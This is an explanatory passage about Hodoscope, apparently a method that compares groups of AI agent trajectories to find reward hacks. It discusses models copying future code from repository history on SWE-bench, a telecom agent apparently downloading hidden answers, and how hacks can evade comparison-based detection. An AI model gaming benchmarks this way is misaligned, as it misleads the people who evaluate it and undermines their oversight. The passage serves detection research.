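Events followed a similar order with the SWE-bench exploit. NIST, the US standards institute, used findings that others had already reported to search its own recordings for models that had read future code in a project's history. NIST points out that because SWE-bench publishes its recordings, people could also go back and assess how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard. A narrow search is easy to repeat over old data once somebody knows what to search for.

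Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow class of attack before building a detector. A search for unknown hacks is compatible with that advice if it uses separate tools for discovery and detection. A broad comparison finds candidates, people decide which ones are hacks, and a narrow rule then raises the alarms. The rule can have a low false positive rate because it covers only one hack. Sometimes no alarm is necessary, as on Commit0, where removing the edit history closed the loophole.

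### What a comparison misses

Hodoscope needs a second group to compare with, and the choice of group determines what it can find. Suppose a hack has density a in the target group, the same density in j of the other K − 1 groups, and zero in the rest. The difference is then:

Δ = a × [1 − j / (K − 1)]

If a model is compared with 14 others and four of them share its habit to the same degree, the difference shrinks to 71 per cent of its original size. If all 14 share it, the difference is zero. This could become a serious problem if developers train their models in similar ways and the models learn the same hacks.

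Comparing tasks instead of models can sometimes help. If every model copied code from the edit history, comparing one model's work with and without access to that history would still reveal the copying. But the team would need both versions of the task, and it may not know which feature to vary.

The summaries can also remove the evidence, because they leave out file names and contents. Downloading a software manual and downloading a file of hidden answers could both become "downloaded a file". The telecom agent that Zheng and colleagues describe might escape notice this way, unless the summary of its motive revealed what it was doing. But removing these details also makes the clusters useful. Without summaries, the first hack on SWE-bench moved from 3rd to 31st place.

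A distinctive cluster may also be harmless. One model may just debug differently from the others, and Hodoscope does not determine whether that difference matters. A person still has to bridge the semantic gap, but once for each cluster instead of once for each alarm.

Very rare misbehaviour is the hardest to find, because a few actions may not form a visible cluster. If one action in 10,000 were a serious breach, the largest group in the data, with 26,375 actions, would contain only two or three breaches. Density weighting would rank them lower, so finding them would require a monitor that judges each action or episode separately.
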